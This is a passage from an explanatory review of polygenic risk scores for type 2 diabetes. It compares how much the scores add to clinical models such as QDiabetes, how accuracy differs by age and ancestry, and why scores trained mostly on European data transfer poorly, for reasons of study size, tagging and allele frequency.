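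They combined the scores with an elastic net, a regression that adds a penalty on squared weights to the lasso penalty. The lasso often keeps one of two closely correlated predictors and drops the other, whereas an elastic net can keep both with smaller weights. They trained it on 130,816 UK Biobank participants, using GWAS that had not included the biobank. Each of the 44 scores is itself a weighted sum of variants, so they could merge them into a single list:

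weight of a variant = Σ (weight of each score × the variant's weight in that score)

For example, a variant might have a weight of 0.02 in a diabetes score that is multiplied by 0.5, and a weight of 0.05 in a risk-factor score that is multiplied by 0.1. Its final weight would be (0.02 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.015. The finished metaPRS has 1.3 million variants.

The metaPRS was only slightly better than the strongest existing score, with an odds ratio per SD of 1.92 compared with 1.89 among people of European ancestry in All of Us. In *Genomic risk prediction of type 2 diabetes*, Armstrong, Srinivasasainagendra and colleagues (2026) tried a smaller version of the same idea and found no meaningful improvement when they added scores for inflammation or blood lipids to a diabetes score.

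The comparison with clinical measurements used 190,293 White British participants, of whom 4,064 developed diabetes within ten years according to hospital or death records. The metaPRS predicted these cases better than family history did (C-index 0.716 versus 0.687) but less well than BMI or HbA1c. Each model also included age, sex and assessment centre, so the score alone would do worse. Ritchie and colleagues then added the metaPRS to each version of QDiabetes.

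| QDiabetes version | C-index without metaPRS | C-index with metaPRS |
|---|---|---|
| No blood test | 0.808 | 0.824 |
| With fasting glucose | 0.773 | 0.790 |
| With HbA1c | 0.866 | 0.871 |

The glucose version did worst because UK Biobank participants had not fasted, so a recent meal could raise their predicted risk. HbA1c improved the basic version by 0.058, more than three times as much as the metaPRS did. Ritchie and colleagues note that Hodgson and colleagues also found that blood tests helped more than genes in British Pakistanis and Bangladeshis.

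### More cases found, more false alarms

A small rise in the C-index can change decisions for many people near a threshold. At a 10% threshold, the basic QDiabetes score classed about 62% of future cases as high risk. When Ritchie and colleagues added the metaPRS, 11.5% of cases moved above the threshold and 3.5% moved below it, a net gain of 8.0%. But a net 3.0% of non-cases also moved above the threshold. Non-cases far outnumbered cases, so the model identified roughly 330 more cases but produced about 5,600 more false alarms, or 17 for each extra case.

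Decision curve analysis offers a way to judge this trade. Choosing a 10% threshold implies that treating ten people is just worthwhile if one of them would otherwise develop diabetes, so each case found is worth up to nine false alarms. The net benefit of a model is

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × p / (1 − p)) / number of people

where p is the threshold. At 10%, p / (1 − p) is one-ninth, and 5,600 false alarms cancel out about 620 true positives. By this measure, adding the metaPRS did more harm than good.

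That result may be largely due to incomplete records. Many of the supposed false alarms may have been people whose GP diagnosed diabetes but who had no hospital record of it. QDiabetes gave 75,153 participants a risk above 5.6%, but only 4.5% of them had recorded diabetes within ten years, which suggests that some cases were missed. UK Biobank's healthier volunteers may also explain part of the gap.

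Hanson and colleagues used cohorts that measured fasting glucose at repeated examinations, so they could detect many cases that hospital records would miss. They found that adding a polygenic score to a model with age, sex, BMI, parental history and fasting glucose improved its net benefit by 3.6% at a 10% threshold and by 7.0% at a 30% threshold. The score was therefore more useful for choosing a small group for an intensive intervention than for a broad programme.

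The trade-off is also better when a false alarm leads only to a blood test. British guidelines recommend using the basic QDiabetes score to select people for blood testing. With the 5.6% threshold, adding the metaPRS increased the number of people selected from 75,153 to 77,495 and the proportion of all future cases selected from 84% to 87%. Both approaches required about 22 tests for each future case identified.

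Ritchie and colleagues also simulated the next step, in which people are identified for preventive treatment if their risk is above 14.3% on the HbA1c version of QDiabetes. Adding the metaPRS at both steps raised the share of future cases identified from 46.9% to 53.3%, and the number of people treated per future case from 5.6 to 6.3.

The comparison with QDiabetes included only White British people, so these results may not hold in other ancestry groups. Ritchie and colleagues tested the metaPRS and other polygenic scores in more ancestry groups. The best score for each group had an odds ratio per SD of 2.30 in people genetically similar to Europeans and 1.37 in people genetically similar to Africans. If the scores are normally distributed, these odds ratios correspond to AUCs of about 0.72 and 0.59 for the score alone.

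### A consistent AUC can hide a failing score

A combined model can have a similar AUC in every ancestry group even if its genetic part works in only some of them. This matters for a recent two-stage model trained on All of Us and tested in UK Biobank. The first stage uses boosted trees to predict diabetes within five years from demographic, clinical and polygenic data. The second stage adds HbA1c or fasting glucose.

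The first stage had an AUC of 0.81 in All of Us and 0.82 in UK Biobank, which is good evidence that the model as a whole works in a different country and health system. The second stage had lower AUCs, 0.78 and 0.77, even though it uses blood tests, the strongest predictors. This may be because people who receive a blood test are more alike in risk and therefore harder to rank.

The developers report consistent performance across sex and ancestry groups. To see how little this might reveal about the polygenic score, suppose that clinical factors alone have an AUC of 0.80 in two groups. After adjustment for those factors, the polygenic score has an odds ratio per SD of 1.5 in group A and 1.2 in group B. If the clinical and genetic parts are independent and follow bell curves, the combined AUC is

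AUC = Φ(√(c² + g²) / √2)

where c is the distance in SDs between the average clinical scores of cases and non-cases, and g is the log of the polygenic odds ratio. An AUC of 0.80 corresponds to a c of 1.19.

| | Group A | Group B | Score with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio per SD | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Combined AUC | 0.813 | 0.803 | 0.800 |
| Odds for a score 2 SDs above average | 2.25 times | 1.44 times | Unchanged |

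Even if the polygenic score had no predictive value, the AUC would fall by only 0.013. A typical fairness test would be too imprecise to detect this drop, since with 200 cases and 7,000 non-cases, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.80 runs from about 0.76 to 0.84. Yet a model that used group A's weight for the score in group B would overestimate the odds of diabetes by more than half for people whose scores are two standard deviations above average.

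The two-stage model predicted significantly better in UK Biobank than a version without genetic data, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁶. Because the biobank is about 95% White, this result could come almost entirely from White participants. Diabetes was also more common in the higher quarters of the polygenic score in both cohorts, but in a cohort of mixed ancestry, an unadjusted score can partly reflect ancestry, as the gap between African Americans and European Americans shows. A convincing test would compare the model with and without the score in each ancestry group, and check calibration at high and low scores.

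Armstrong and colleagues made the first of these comparisons in 7,580 Americans with HIV, who have an increased risk of diabetes.

| Model | AUC in Black participants | AUC in White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and genetic background | 0.702 | 0.687 |
| With clinical factors | 0.797 | 0.765 |
| With clinical factors and polygenic score | 0.804 | 0.783 |

The full model had a higher AUC in Black participants than in White participants, but the polygenic score added only 0.007 to the AUC in the Black group, compared with 0.018 in the White group. The model would seem to favour Black participants if it were judged by the full AUC alone.

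The clinical part of the model probably looks stronger than it would when predicting future diabetes. Some participants already had diabetes when the study assessed them, and the clinical factors included statins, which doctors often prescribe because a patient has diabetes. In a separate cohort of people without HIV, where the model did not include statins, clinical factors gave an AUC of only 0.653 in Black participants. Adding the polygenic score raised it to 0.696, so a weak score can improve prediction a good deal when the other predictors are also weak.

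### A model without genes

Kaiser Permanente, an American health care provider, has developed a model that uses only information already in its patients' records. Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine's *Machine-learning model identifies adults at highest risk for type 2 diabetes* (2026) describes the results, which researchers presented at a conference in June. The study included 3,365,464 adults aged 18 to 70 in Northern California. The model's predictors included clinical measurements, prescriptions, use of health care, and the income level, walkability and food environment of a patient's neighbourhood. The researchers used a super learner, which combines the predictions of several algorithms.

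For diabetes within one year, the model had an AUC of 0.883 in patients set aside for testing. This is not directly comparable to the 0.871 for QDiabetes with HbA1c and the metaPRS. Kaiser's patients included many young adults, who are easy to rank below older ones, and predicting diabetes one year ahead is easier than predicting it over ten. The test patients also came from the same health system and period as the training patients.

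The average predicted risk was 1.03%, close to the observed 1.01%. However, the calibration slope was 1.26, compared with 1 for a perfectly calibrated model. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close together, so the model tends to underestimate high risks and overestimate low ones.

The researchers set a threshold of 1.2%, which flagged about a fifth of patients, including 80% of those who developed diabetes within a year and 19% of those who did not. About 25 people would need an evaluation for each case found. HCPLive (2026) reports that over periods of up to ten years, the model identified 74% of cases and wrongly flagged 18% of non-cases.

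A polygenic score would have to improve on a model like Kaiser's to justify the cost of genotyping everyone. Kaiser's model avoids genetic weights that work poorly in some ancestry groups, but it depends on medical records, which are less complete for some patients than for others. Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine gives no results by race or ancestry, so it provides no evidence that the model works equally well in different groups.

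### When genes add most

How much a polygenic score improves prediction depends on what doctors already know about the patient. *Polygenic scores for longitudinal prediction of incident type 2 diabetes* (Mandla, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 14,712 primary-care patients in Massachusetts, followed for up to 16 years. When the other predictors were only age, sex and genetic background, the polygenic score raised the C-index by 0.065. In the 7,331 patients who also had a recorded family history and measurements of BMI, blood pressure, glucose and blood lipids, it raised the C-index by only 0.01. The score's hazard ratio per SD fell from 1.76 to 1.48.

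The smaller gain seems to come mainly from overlap between the score and the clinical measurements, because the hazard ratio before adjustment for clinical factors was similar in all the patient groups that Mandla and colleagues compared. The patients with full records were also older and had more illnesses, which could explain part of the difference.

The polygenic score was also more strongly associated with diabetes in patients who seemed to be at low risk. Its hazard ratio per SD was 1.88 in patients under 40 and 1.74 in older patients. It was 1.78 in patients with a BMI below 27.5 and 1.65 in those with a higher BMI. Some patients with good clinical measurements had the same risk as others with worse ones. The table compares the median predicted risk of patients with low clinical risk in the top third of the polygenic score with that of patients with high clinical risk in the bottom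 third.

| Clinical measure and dividing line | Low clinical risk, high polygenic score | High clinical risk, low polygenic score |
|---|---|---|
| Age 40 | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| BMI of 27.5 | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Glucose of 100 mg/dL | 9.9% | 13.2% |
| Median of the full clinical score | 10.3% | 9.8% |

In Mandla and colleagues' model, a high polygenic score could outweigh youth or a low BMI, but not a normal glucose level. Among patients with normal glucose, predicted risk was still about three times as high in the top third of the score as in the bottom third (9.9% compared with 3.0%). These predictions may make the model look more accurate than it is, because the researchers fitted and applied it to the same patients. Mass General Research Institute's *Researchers Develop Genetic Risk Scores for Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) also reports that the multi-ancestry scores by Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues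 identified at-risk people with normal blood sugar.

Hanson and colleagues found a larger difference by age. When they added the polygenic score to clinical factors and fasting glucose, the C-statistic rose by 0.018 in people under 55 but by only 0.004 in older people. Fasting glucose showed the opposite pattern, raising the C-statistic by 0.013 in the younger group and 0.098 in the older one. By late middle age, elevated glucose often already reflects much of the risk that the score could have predicted earlier.

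A genetic score may not improve prediction most in the ancestry groups where it is most strongly associated with diabetes. After correcting for participants who were also in the GWAS used to build the score, Hanson and colleagues found a hazard ratio per 5,000 risk alleles of 1.27 in African Americans and 1.57 in European Americans. But adding the score raised the C-statistic by similar amounts, 0.015 in African Americans and 0.010 in European Americans. BMI predicted diabetes less well in African Americans, which left more room for the score to improve prediction.

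The evidence for equal benefit is weak. All the African American cohorts had contributed to the GWAS, so the researchers could not check the correction in an independent one. The correction reduced the hazard ratio from 1.65 to 1.27 but left the gain in the C-statistic almost unchanged, although a much weaker predictor should normally add less. The confidence interval for that gain is also wide (0.005 to 0.025). In the Massachusetts study, 86% of patients were White and 3.6% were Black, and the score performed worse in patients of non-European ancestry.

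Genetic prediction is most useful for younger adults who have not had a recent glucose or HbA1c test, especially if a biobank or health service has already genotyped them. For an older patient with a recent HbA1c result, a polygenic score will seldom change the risk estimate enough to affect a decision.

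## How far genetic prediction falls across ancestry groups

A polygenic score can improve a risk model for a group only if it ranks people in that group well. The largest comparison of groups so far is *Polygenic risk score for type 2 diabetes shows context-dependent effects across populations*, by Guo, Cai and colleagues (2025). It covered 918,185 people: 244,637 with type 2 diabetes, 637,891 without it and 35,657 with prediabetes. About 83,000 came from Population Architecture using Genomics and Epidemiology (PAGE), a set of ethnically diverse American studies. The rest came from 13 other biobanks and cohorts, including All of Us and the Million Veteran Program. The study grouped people by self-reported race or ethnicity, not genetic ancestry.

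### The same score in different groups

Guo and colleagues first compared four scores in PAGE, each built with data from several ancestries. The first, a 2022 score (PGS002308), was built with PRS-CSx from GWAS of European, East Asian and African American participants. It was also the best of the eight scores that Hanson and colleagues tested. The second used the same method with larger GWAS and added Hispanic and South Asian data. The third combined five population-specific scores with weights fitted in PAGE, and the fourth used only 582 significant variants. The four scores' confidence intervals overlapped, but the 2022 score was slightly ahead in most groups, so Guo and colleagues used it in all later analyses.

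The score was standardised within each group, using the people without diabetes as the reference, so differences between the groups' average scores do not affect the results. The table shows how much the score added to a model with age, sex, BMI and ten principal components.

| Self-reported group | Cases in the whole study | AUC gain in PAGE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6,999 | 5.2 |
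| White or European | 148,230 | 4.8 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 32,440 | 4.5 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 1,694 | 4.1 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 177 | 4.0 |
| African, African American or Black | 52,159 | 1.8 |

By this measure, the loss was large in Black participants, whose gain was less than 40% of that in White participants. It was small in the Hispanic and Native Hawaiian groups and absent in the Asian group. The odds ratio per SD was 1.78 in PAGE as a whole and 1.45 in Black participants. Results in the other 13 cohorts were similar. Ritchie and colleagues found a comparable drop when they tested the metaPRS and other scores.

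The true loss in Black participants may be larger. Guo and colleagues state that none of their participants contributed to the GWAS behind the score. However, Hanson and colleagues report that African American members of the three cohorts Guo and colleagues used (ARIC, CARDIA and MESA) did contribute. Unless Guo and colleagues removed those members, the overlap would inflate the figure of 1.45.

The score seems to reflect much the same biology in every group. Among people without diabetes, those with higher scores consistently had slightly higher fasting glucose across groups. Guo and colleagues also tested the score against 1,815 recorded conditions in five biobanks. The odds ratios in White participants correlated with those in Asian, Black and Hispanic participants at 0.64 to 0.73.

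### From an odds ratio to an AUC

The formula introduced earlier for converting an odds ratio per SD into an AUC follows from its assumption of equally wide bell curves. Suppose that the scores of people without diabetes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and that the scores of people with diabetes follow a curve of the same width with a mean of d. Dividing the height of the second curve by that of the first shows that each extra SD multiplies the odds of diabetes by e^d, so d is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. The difference between the score of a random case and that of a random non-case then has a mean of d and an SD of √2, because the two variances add up. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

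AUC = Φ(ln OR / √2)

An odds ratio of 1.45 has a natural logarithm of 0.37. Dividing by √2 gives 0.26, and Φ(0.26) is 0.60. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the PAGE results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Participants | Odds ratio per SD | Implied AUC of the score alone | Odds in the top tenth relative to the middle fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.45 (1.39–1.50) | 0.60 (0.59–0.61) | 1.75 (1.54–2.00) |
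| All groups | 1.78 (1.75–1.82) | 0.66 (0.65–0.66) | 2.37 (2.24–2.51) |
| American Indian | 3.51 (2.41–5.10) | 0.81 (0.73–0.88) | 6.96 (2.25–21.56) |

The formula seems to overestimate the AUC slightly. Guo and colleagues report an overall odds ratio of 1.75 and an AUC of 0.641, whereas the formula gives 0.654 for that odds ratio. The formula assumes that the odds rise by the same factor at every level of the score, but in PAGE they rose less at the top. With an odds ratio of 1.78 per SD, the top tenth should have about 2.8 times the odds of the middle fifth, but the observed figure was 2.37. The formula also treats the odds ratio as unadjusted, although this one was adjusted for age, sex and BMI.

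The American Indian result needs more caution. An AUC of 0.81 from DNA alone would be far above the 0.64 to 0.67 that diabetes scores usually reach in Europeans. It is also hard to reconcile with the gain of only 4.0 points from adding the score to the other predictors in the same group. If the score and the other predictors were independent, an odds ratio of 3.51 would raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.89, a gain of nearly 9 points. The gain would be as small as 4 points only if the model without the score already had an AUC of about 0.90. With at most 177 cases and more than a dozen other predictors, either the AUC of 0.81 or the 4.0-point gain could be quite inaccurate.

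A study with more cases found a much weaker association. Wedekind, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *The utility of a type 2 diabetes polygenic score*, followed 2,333 adults from an Indigenous population in the southwestern United States, of whom 640 developed diabetes. The best of ten scores had a hazard ratio per SD of 1.31, or 1.27 after adjustment for clinical measurements. That score contained only 293 variants, all from a European GWAS, and was used to predict new cases, so one would expect a lower figure than the 3.51 in PAGE. Even so, the difference is too large to treat the PAGE figure as typical of Native Americans, who belong to many distinct populations.

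A score that ranks people weakly can still separate those with very different absolute risks where diabetes is common. In the same study, 20.5% of adults with scores in the lowest tenth developed diabetes within ten years, compared with 42.5% of those in the highest tenth.

### Differences within groups

A score's accuracy also depends on who is in the group. Guo and colleagues combined the results from all their cohorts and compared people by age, sex, blood pressure and weight.

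| Characteristic | Odds ratio per SD |
|---|---|
| Age | 1.91 up to 50; 1.85 from 50 to 60; 1.81 from 60 to 70; 1.68 over 70 |
| Sex | 1.91 in men; 1.74 in women |
| Hypertension | 1.87 without; 1.83 with |
| Weight | 1.89 if neither overweight nor obese; 1.96 if overweight; 1.76 if obese |

The odds ratio is highest in overweight people, and only obesity lowers it, although the paper's abstract describes the score as working better in people who are "not obese or overweight". The difference for hypertension is statistically significant mainly because the study is so large. Age and sex matter more. The formula above gives an AUC of 0.68 in the youngest group and 0.64 in the oldest. This drop is over half the difference between PAGE as a whole and its Black participants.

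Guo and colleagues suggest that older people have had longer to accumulate other causes of diabetes, so genes account for a smaller share of their risk. They suggest that the difference between the sexes may arise because some variants have larger effects in men, and possibly because doctors diagnose men more often. The pattern with age continues into childhood. Wedekind and colleagues found a hazard ratio of 1.49 in people first examined between ages 5 and 19, compared with 1.27 in adults.

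A difference in age can hide a difference between ancestry groups, or create one. Among people under 55, Hanson and colleagues found a hazard ratio per 5,000 risk alleles of 1.97 in European Americans and 1.79 in African Americans. Among people aged 55 and over, it was 1.36 in European Americans and 1.45 in African Americans. Neither difference was statistically significant, and these figures are not corrected for overlap with the GWAS. But researchers who recruited only older people could easily conclude that the score works equally well in both groups.

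The mix of men and women can have a similar effect. PAGE includes the Women's Health Initiative, while most members of the Million Veteran Program are men. If one ancestry group came mostly from the Women's Health Initiative and another mostly from the Million Veteran Program, part of the gap between the groups would come from differences between women and men.

### How comparisons between studies mislead

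Many published comparisons of AUCs between populations use models with different predictors. Pasookhush, Surawit and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of polygenic risk scores for metabolic and cardiovascular traits*, tested 20 diabetes scores in 4,879 Thai adults, 300 of whom had diabetes. Six scores were significantly associated with the disease. The researchers highlighted one with an AUC of 0.70, which they described as higher than the 0.56 to 0.58 in the original study. But their model also included age and sex, and the people with diabetes were older than those without it.

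In *Genome-wide association study and trans-ethnic meta-analysis identify novel susceptibility loci*, Elashi, Toor and colleagues (2024) tested a European score in Qatar Biobank. The score alone had an AUC of 0.56, compared with 0.66 in Europeans. Adding age, sex and BMI raised the AUC to 0.83, compared with 0.73 in Europeans. The higher AUC in Qatar Biobank seems to be at least partly due to age, because participants with diabetes were on average 16 years older than those without it. In a sample matched for age and sex, the AUC fell to 0.61.

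Age alone could account for the high figures in both countries. The third column below shows the estimated AUC for age alone, assuming ages follow normal distributions.

| Country | Typical age with and without diabetes | Estimated AUC of age alone | Published AUC of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 43 and 35 (medians) | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qatar | 51 and 35 (means) | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The Thai odds ratio of 1.59 is also misleading when compared with the others in this section. Its confidence interval, 1.11 to 2.26, is about three times as wide on the log scale as expected for an effect per SD with 300 cases, so the odds ratio probably refers to a different unit. The p-value suggests an odds ratio of roughly 1.2 per SD, which corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.55. Over six years of follow-up, each of the upper three quarters of the score had a higher rate of diabetes than the lowest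 quarter, but the excess was smallest in the top quarter.

These results give little indication of how well the strongest current scores would work in Thailand. The favoured score has only 35 variants, 24 of which were available in the Thai data. Pasookhush and colleagues had reliable data for about 13% of the standard panel of common variants that methods such as PRS-CS use, so they had to leave out most scores with a million variants or more.

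Elashi and colleagues also tested a multi-ancestry score, which did better than the European one, with an AUC of 0.65 in the matched sample. However, they report finding 469 variants from the European score and 149,851 from the multi-ancestry score in their data, whereas the original European score has 171,249 variants and the original multi-ancestry score has 582. The paper must therefore have swapped the labels, at least for these counts. If the same mistake affected the analysis, the European score did better.

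The choice of controls also affects how accurate a score appears. In PAGE, Guo and colleagues compared people with diabetes to people who had neither diabetes nor prediabetes. Leaving out borderline cases makes a score look more accurate and can exclude much of a population. Of the 3,836 Greenlanders in the study, 2,824 had prediabetes and only 426 counted as controls. Elashi and colleagues included people with prediabetes among the controls when they tested their scores, which makes cases harder to distinguish from controls.

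Studies also define cases differently. The Thai study included diagnosis codes for all types of diabetes, including type 1. Even codes for a specific type can be wrong. In the five biobanks where Guo and colleagues compared recorded conditions, each SD increase in the type 2 score was associated with 63% higher odds of a type 1 diagnosis. The two diseases may share some genetic causes, but the researchers also suspect doctors recorded some type 2 patients as having type 1.

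Pooling ancestry groups can mislead even within one biobank. Among people with diabetes in All of Us, those in the top tenth of the score were diagnosed 8.9 years earlier than those in the bottom tenth. Within groups, the difference was 2.5 years for White, 3.8 for Black, 4.9 for Hispanic and 10.2 for Asian participants. The pooled figure is far too high to be an average of these, since Asian participants are a small minority in All of Us. The top tenth probably contained more people from groups in which diabetes starts earlier, so the pooled difference reflected group membership as well as genetic risk.

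### Populations with little or no training data

The fairest tests use the same score, method and predictors in the populations being compared. *Associations of polygenic risk scores for type 2 diabetes with metabolic measures*, by Ramirez-Luzuriaga and colleagues, comes close. It tested seven scores in 1,990 people from Guam and Saipan, mostly Pacific Islanders and some Filipinos. GWAS of diabetes have included almost no Pacific Islanders. The scores' odds ratios per SD ranged from 1.39 to 1.81, and adding the best score to a model with age, sex and principal components raised the AUC from 0.778 to 0.800.

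The researchers then repeated the analysis in 9,285 European Americans. They compared the groups by a fixed number of risk alleles because a standard deviation can represent a different amount of genetic risk in each population. For the 2022 score that Guo and colleagues chose, the odds ratio per 5,000 risk alleles was 2.19 in the islanders and 2.34 in the European Americans, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.48).

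The loss was therefore small or absent, but the estimate is imprecise. The confidence intervals include effects in the islanders from about 30% weaker to 14% stronger on the logarithmic scale. The sample was also unusual. Ramirez-Luzuriaga and colleagues recruited partly through dialysis centres; 41% of participants had diabetes and 16% had kidney failure. Excluding those with kidney failure barely changed the results.

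Genetic prediction appears to lose more accuracy in South Asians. Guo and colleagues grouped them with East Asians, so the large AUC gain in that group may not apply to them. In British Pakistanis and Bangladeshis, Hodgson and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.57 per SD, which implies an AUC of about 0.63 for the score alone, compared with 0.66 in UK Biobank for Mahajan's score, built by the same method. Adding Hodgson's score to age, sex and principal components raised the AUC by 0.032 in the British South Asians.

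Several features of the study probably inflated the score's measured performance. Hodgson and colleagues chose its p-value threshold within the same cohort, and the GWAS used to build it included 9,004 people of Pakistani ancestry with diabetes and 12,066 without. The cohort's participants also had a mean age of only 39 at entry, and scores tend to work better in younger people. However, a newer method might have produced a more predictive score.

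The same study tested individual variants and found that 76 of the 338 regions of DNA associated with diabetes in Europeans were also associated with it in the British South Asians. If every region had the same effect in both populations, about 101 would be expected to show an association in a sample of that size. Most of the regions that showed no association may therefore have done so because the sample was too small.

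Genetic prediction probably loses the most accuracy in African populations, which also have the least data. Wade, Padoa and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into the genetic aetiology of diabetes in Africa*, found only two GWAS of type 2 diabetes specifically in African populations, with 5,231 and 4,347 participants, some of whom were in both. One of the two tests of polygenic scores they describe compared 5,200 Africans with larger groups of African Americans and European Americans. The score was associated with diabetes in all three groups but was least useful in the Africans. Wade and colleagues note that the study did not report the size of the difference.

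The second test used data from several African countries to compare genetic scores derived from African American, European and multi-ethnic GWAS. With clinical risk factors in the model, the African American and multi-ethnic scores had almost the same AUC, 0.698 and 0.699. The African American score performed more consistently across countries and was the best predictor when the researchers combined the countries' data. Because the AUCs include clinical factors, they do not show how much the genetic scores contributed.

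Missed diagnoses could make genetic scores look less accurate in such tests than they are. According to the review *Polygenic Risk Score in African populations*, about 60% of Africans with diabetes do not know they have it, the highest share of any continent.

An average for Africa could also hide large differences between its populations. *Transferability of genetic risk scores in African populations* tested scores for blood lipids, using weights derived from African American data. The score for LDL cholesterol explained 8.14% of the variation among South African Zulu participants but only 0.026% among Ugandans. The accuracy of diabetes scores may not vary as much, but accuracy in African Americans, whose African ancestry is mainly West African, is a poor guide to accuracy in eastern or southern Africa.

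## Why genetic prediction falls across ancestry groups

Adding a polygenic score to a diabetes model improves prediction about as much in Asian Americans as in White Americans, but less than half as much in Black Americans. The difference depends on who took part in the GWAS behind the score and which variants those studies could find. It also depends on how well those variants mark the ones that cause disease, how common they are in each population, and whether genes or living conditions affect risk differently between populations.

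### Few participants in the association studies

The first GWAS of type 2 diabetes, in 2007, compared 661 French people who had the disease with 614 who did not. *High-Throughput Approaches* describes how European and American groups then pooled their data in a consortium called DIAGRAM. Wade and colleagues report that the first GWAS of the disease in Africa came only in 2019.

| GWAS | Cases of type 2 diabetes | Participants |
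|---|---|---|
| First GWAS (2007) | 661 | French |
| DIAGRAM (2012) | 12,171 | European descent |
| First GWAS in Africa (2019) | 2,342 | Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Large East Asian GWAS (2020) | 77,418 | 23 East Asian studies |
| Type 2 Diabetes Global Genomics Initiative (2024) | 428,452 | Six ancestry groups |
| Mexico City Prospective Study (2026) | 19,431 | Mexican, mostly of mixed ancestry |

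The DIAGRAM figure comes from *High-Throughput Approaches onto Uncover (Epi)Genomic Architecture of Type 2 Diabetes*, the East Asian figure from *Genetics of Type 2 Diabetes*, and the 2024 figure from *The effect of type 2 diabetes genetic predisposition on non-cardiovascular comorbidities*. In *Type 2 diabetes genetics in 125,000 admixed adults from Mexico City*, Torres, Berumen and colleagues (2026) found 86 associations, 21 of them new. But they describe Latin Americans as markedly underrepresented in genomic research.

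The 2024 study included about 2.5 million people, 40% of them of non-European ancestry. Prasad and colleagues report that it found 1,289 independent signals, 46% of them because it included previously underrepresented groups. But its African ancestry data came from African Americans and South Africans, which leaves out most of the continent. Many published scores still rely on older, mostly European GWAS.

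Small studies miss most of the variants that a score needs. Suppose a risk allele has a frequency of 30% in a population, and each copy raises the log-odds of diabetes by 0.1, an odds ratio of 1.11. In a study the size of the first African GWAS, the standard error of the estimated effect would be about 0.043. The estimate would typically be 2.3 standard errors from zero, but genome-wide significance requires about 5.5, so the study would have roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of detecting the variant. A study would need about 28,000 people, half of them with diabetes, to have a 50% chance of detecting it.

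Recruiting more Europeans does not close the relative gap in prediction accuracy between ancestry groups. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, simulated European GWAS of between 100,000 and 300,000 people and found that larger studies improved prediction by the same proportion in every group.

### What a tag variant explains

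The variants that a GWAS detects are often only tags for causal variants nearby. The variation in risk that a tag explains is

variance explained = r² × 2p(1−p)β²

Here β is the effect of each copy of the causal allele, p is that allele's frequency, and r² is the squared correlation between the tag and the causal variant. The term 2p(1−p) is the variance in the number of copies people carry. The table compares two populations that both have a β of 0.1.

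| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the causal allele (p) | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Squared correlation with the tag (r²) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Variance due to the causal variant | 0.0042 | 0.00095 |
| Variance the tag explains | 0.0038 | 0.0004 |

The tag explains only a tenth as much variance in population 2, although the biology is identical. The lower frequency accounts for a factor of 4.4 and the weaker correlation for a factor of 2.25. Replacing the tag with the causal variant would recover only the factor of 2.25, because few people in population 2 carry the risk allele. Other risk alleles may be common in population 2, but a GWAS in population 1 could easily miss them.

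The tag's original weight is also wrong in population 2. The correlation itself falls from 0.95 to 0.63, so if the tag and the causal variant are equally common within each population, the best weight is a third lower in population 2. In some parts of the genome, the correlation may even change sign between populations, and the score then adds risk where it should subtract it.

Wang, Guo and colleagues measured the combined effect of tagging and frequency by simulating traits in UK Biobank participants, with the same causal variants and effects in every ancestry group. They measured accuracy as the share of variation explained. Scores trained on Europeans kept 91% of their accuracy in South Asians, 77% in East Asians and 46% in people of African ancestry. The researchers also tried a formula that treated the variants in the score as causal, so that only frequencies mattered. It predicted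 about twice the accuracy they observed in the African ancestry group, which suggests that poor tagging reduces accuracy there more than differences in frequency do.

A difference in a variant's frequency can also make a score more accurate. One variant with a large effect on LDL cholesterol has a frequency of 3% in European reference samples and 16% in African ones. In people of African ancestry, a European cholesterol score kept 40% of its accuracy with this variant and only 16% without it.

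One population can have more of some risk alleles and fewer of others than another population, so differences in allele frequency do not show which has the higher genetic risk. Kleman, Lin and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of populations in *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* and found no relationship between the amount of genetic variation due to frequency differences and the difference in the populations' average genetic values.

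### Why African ancestry populations are hardest to serve

When parents pass on their DNA, recombination shuffles it and gradually breaks up the correlations between neighbouring variants. If c is the chance that recombination separates two variants in one generation, their expected correlation after t generations is roughly

r(t) = r(0) × (1 − c)^t

For variants 50,000 letters apart, c is about 0.0005. A perfect correlation would fall to 0.37 after 2,000 generations and to 0.08 after 5,000.

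Most people outside Africa descend largely from relatively small groups that left the continent. Those groups carried only part of Africa's genetic diversity, and their small size created new correlations between variants over long stretches of DNA. Populations that stayed in Africa kept more variants, and recombination had more time to shorten their correlated stretches. A tag variant that works well in Europeans can therefore be too far from the causal variant to mark it in Nigerians. Genotyping arrays and reference panels add to the problem because they cover African variation less well, although newer panels reduce this gap.

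European studies cannot detect some African risk variants. The second African GWAS found a candidate signal near the *AGMO* gene, at a position where most populations outside Africa have no variation, according to Wade and colleagues. Other groups also have their own risk variants. *An ancestry-enriched HNF4A variant and GP2 reveal distinct mechanisms* (Hodgson, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes one in South Asians, and Prasad and colleagues list others first associated with diabetes in Latin American, American Indian and Japanese people.

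A score that is missing a variant can even get the direction of a difference between groups wrong. Many people of African ancestry carry a variant called Duffy-null, which lowers the number of neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. This variant is so rare in White British people that scores trained on them leave it out. One such score predicted above-average neutrophil counts for African Americans, whose actual counts tend to be below average.

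### Accuracy declines with genetic distance

The neutrophil example comes from Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, who measured how accuracy changes from person to person. They first calculated each person's genetic distance from the training data. This is the straight-line distance between the person and the centre of the training group on a graph of principal components, in this case with 20 dimensions:

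d = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₂₀²)

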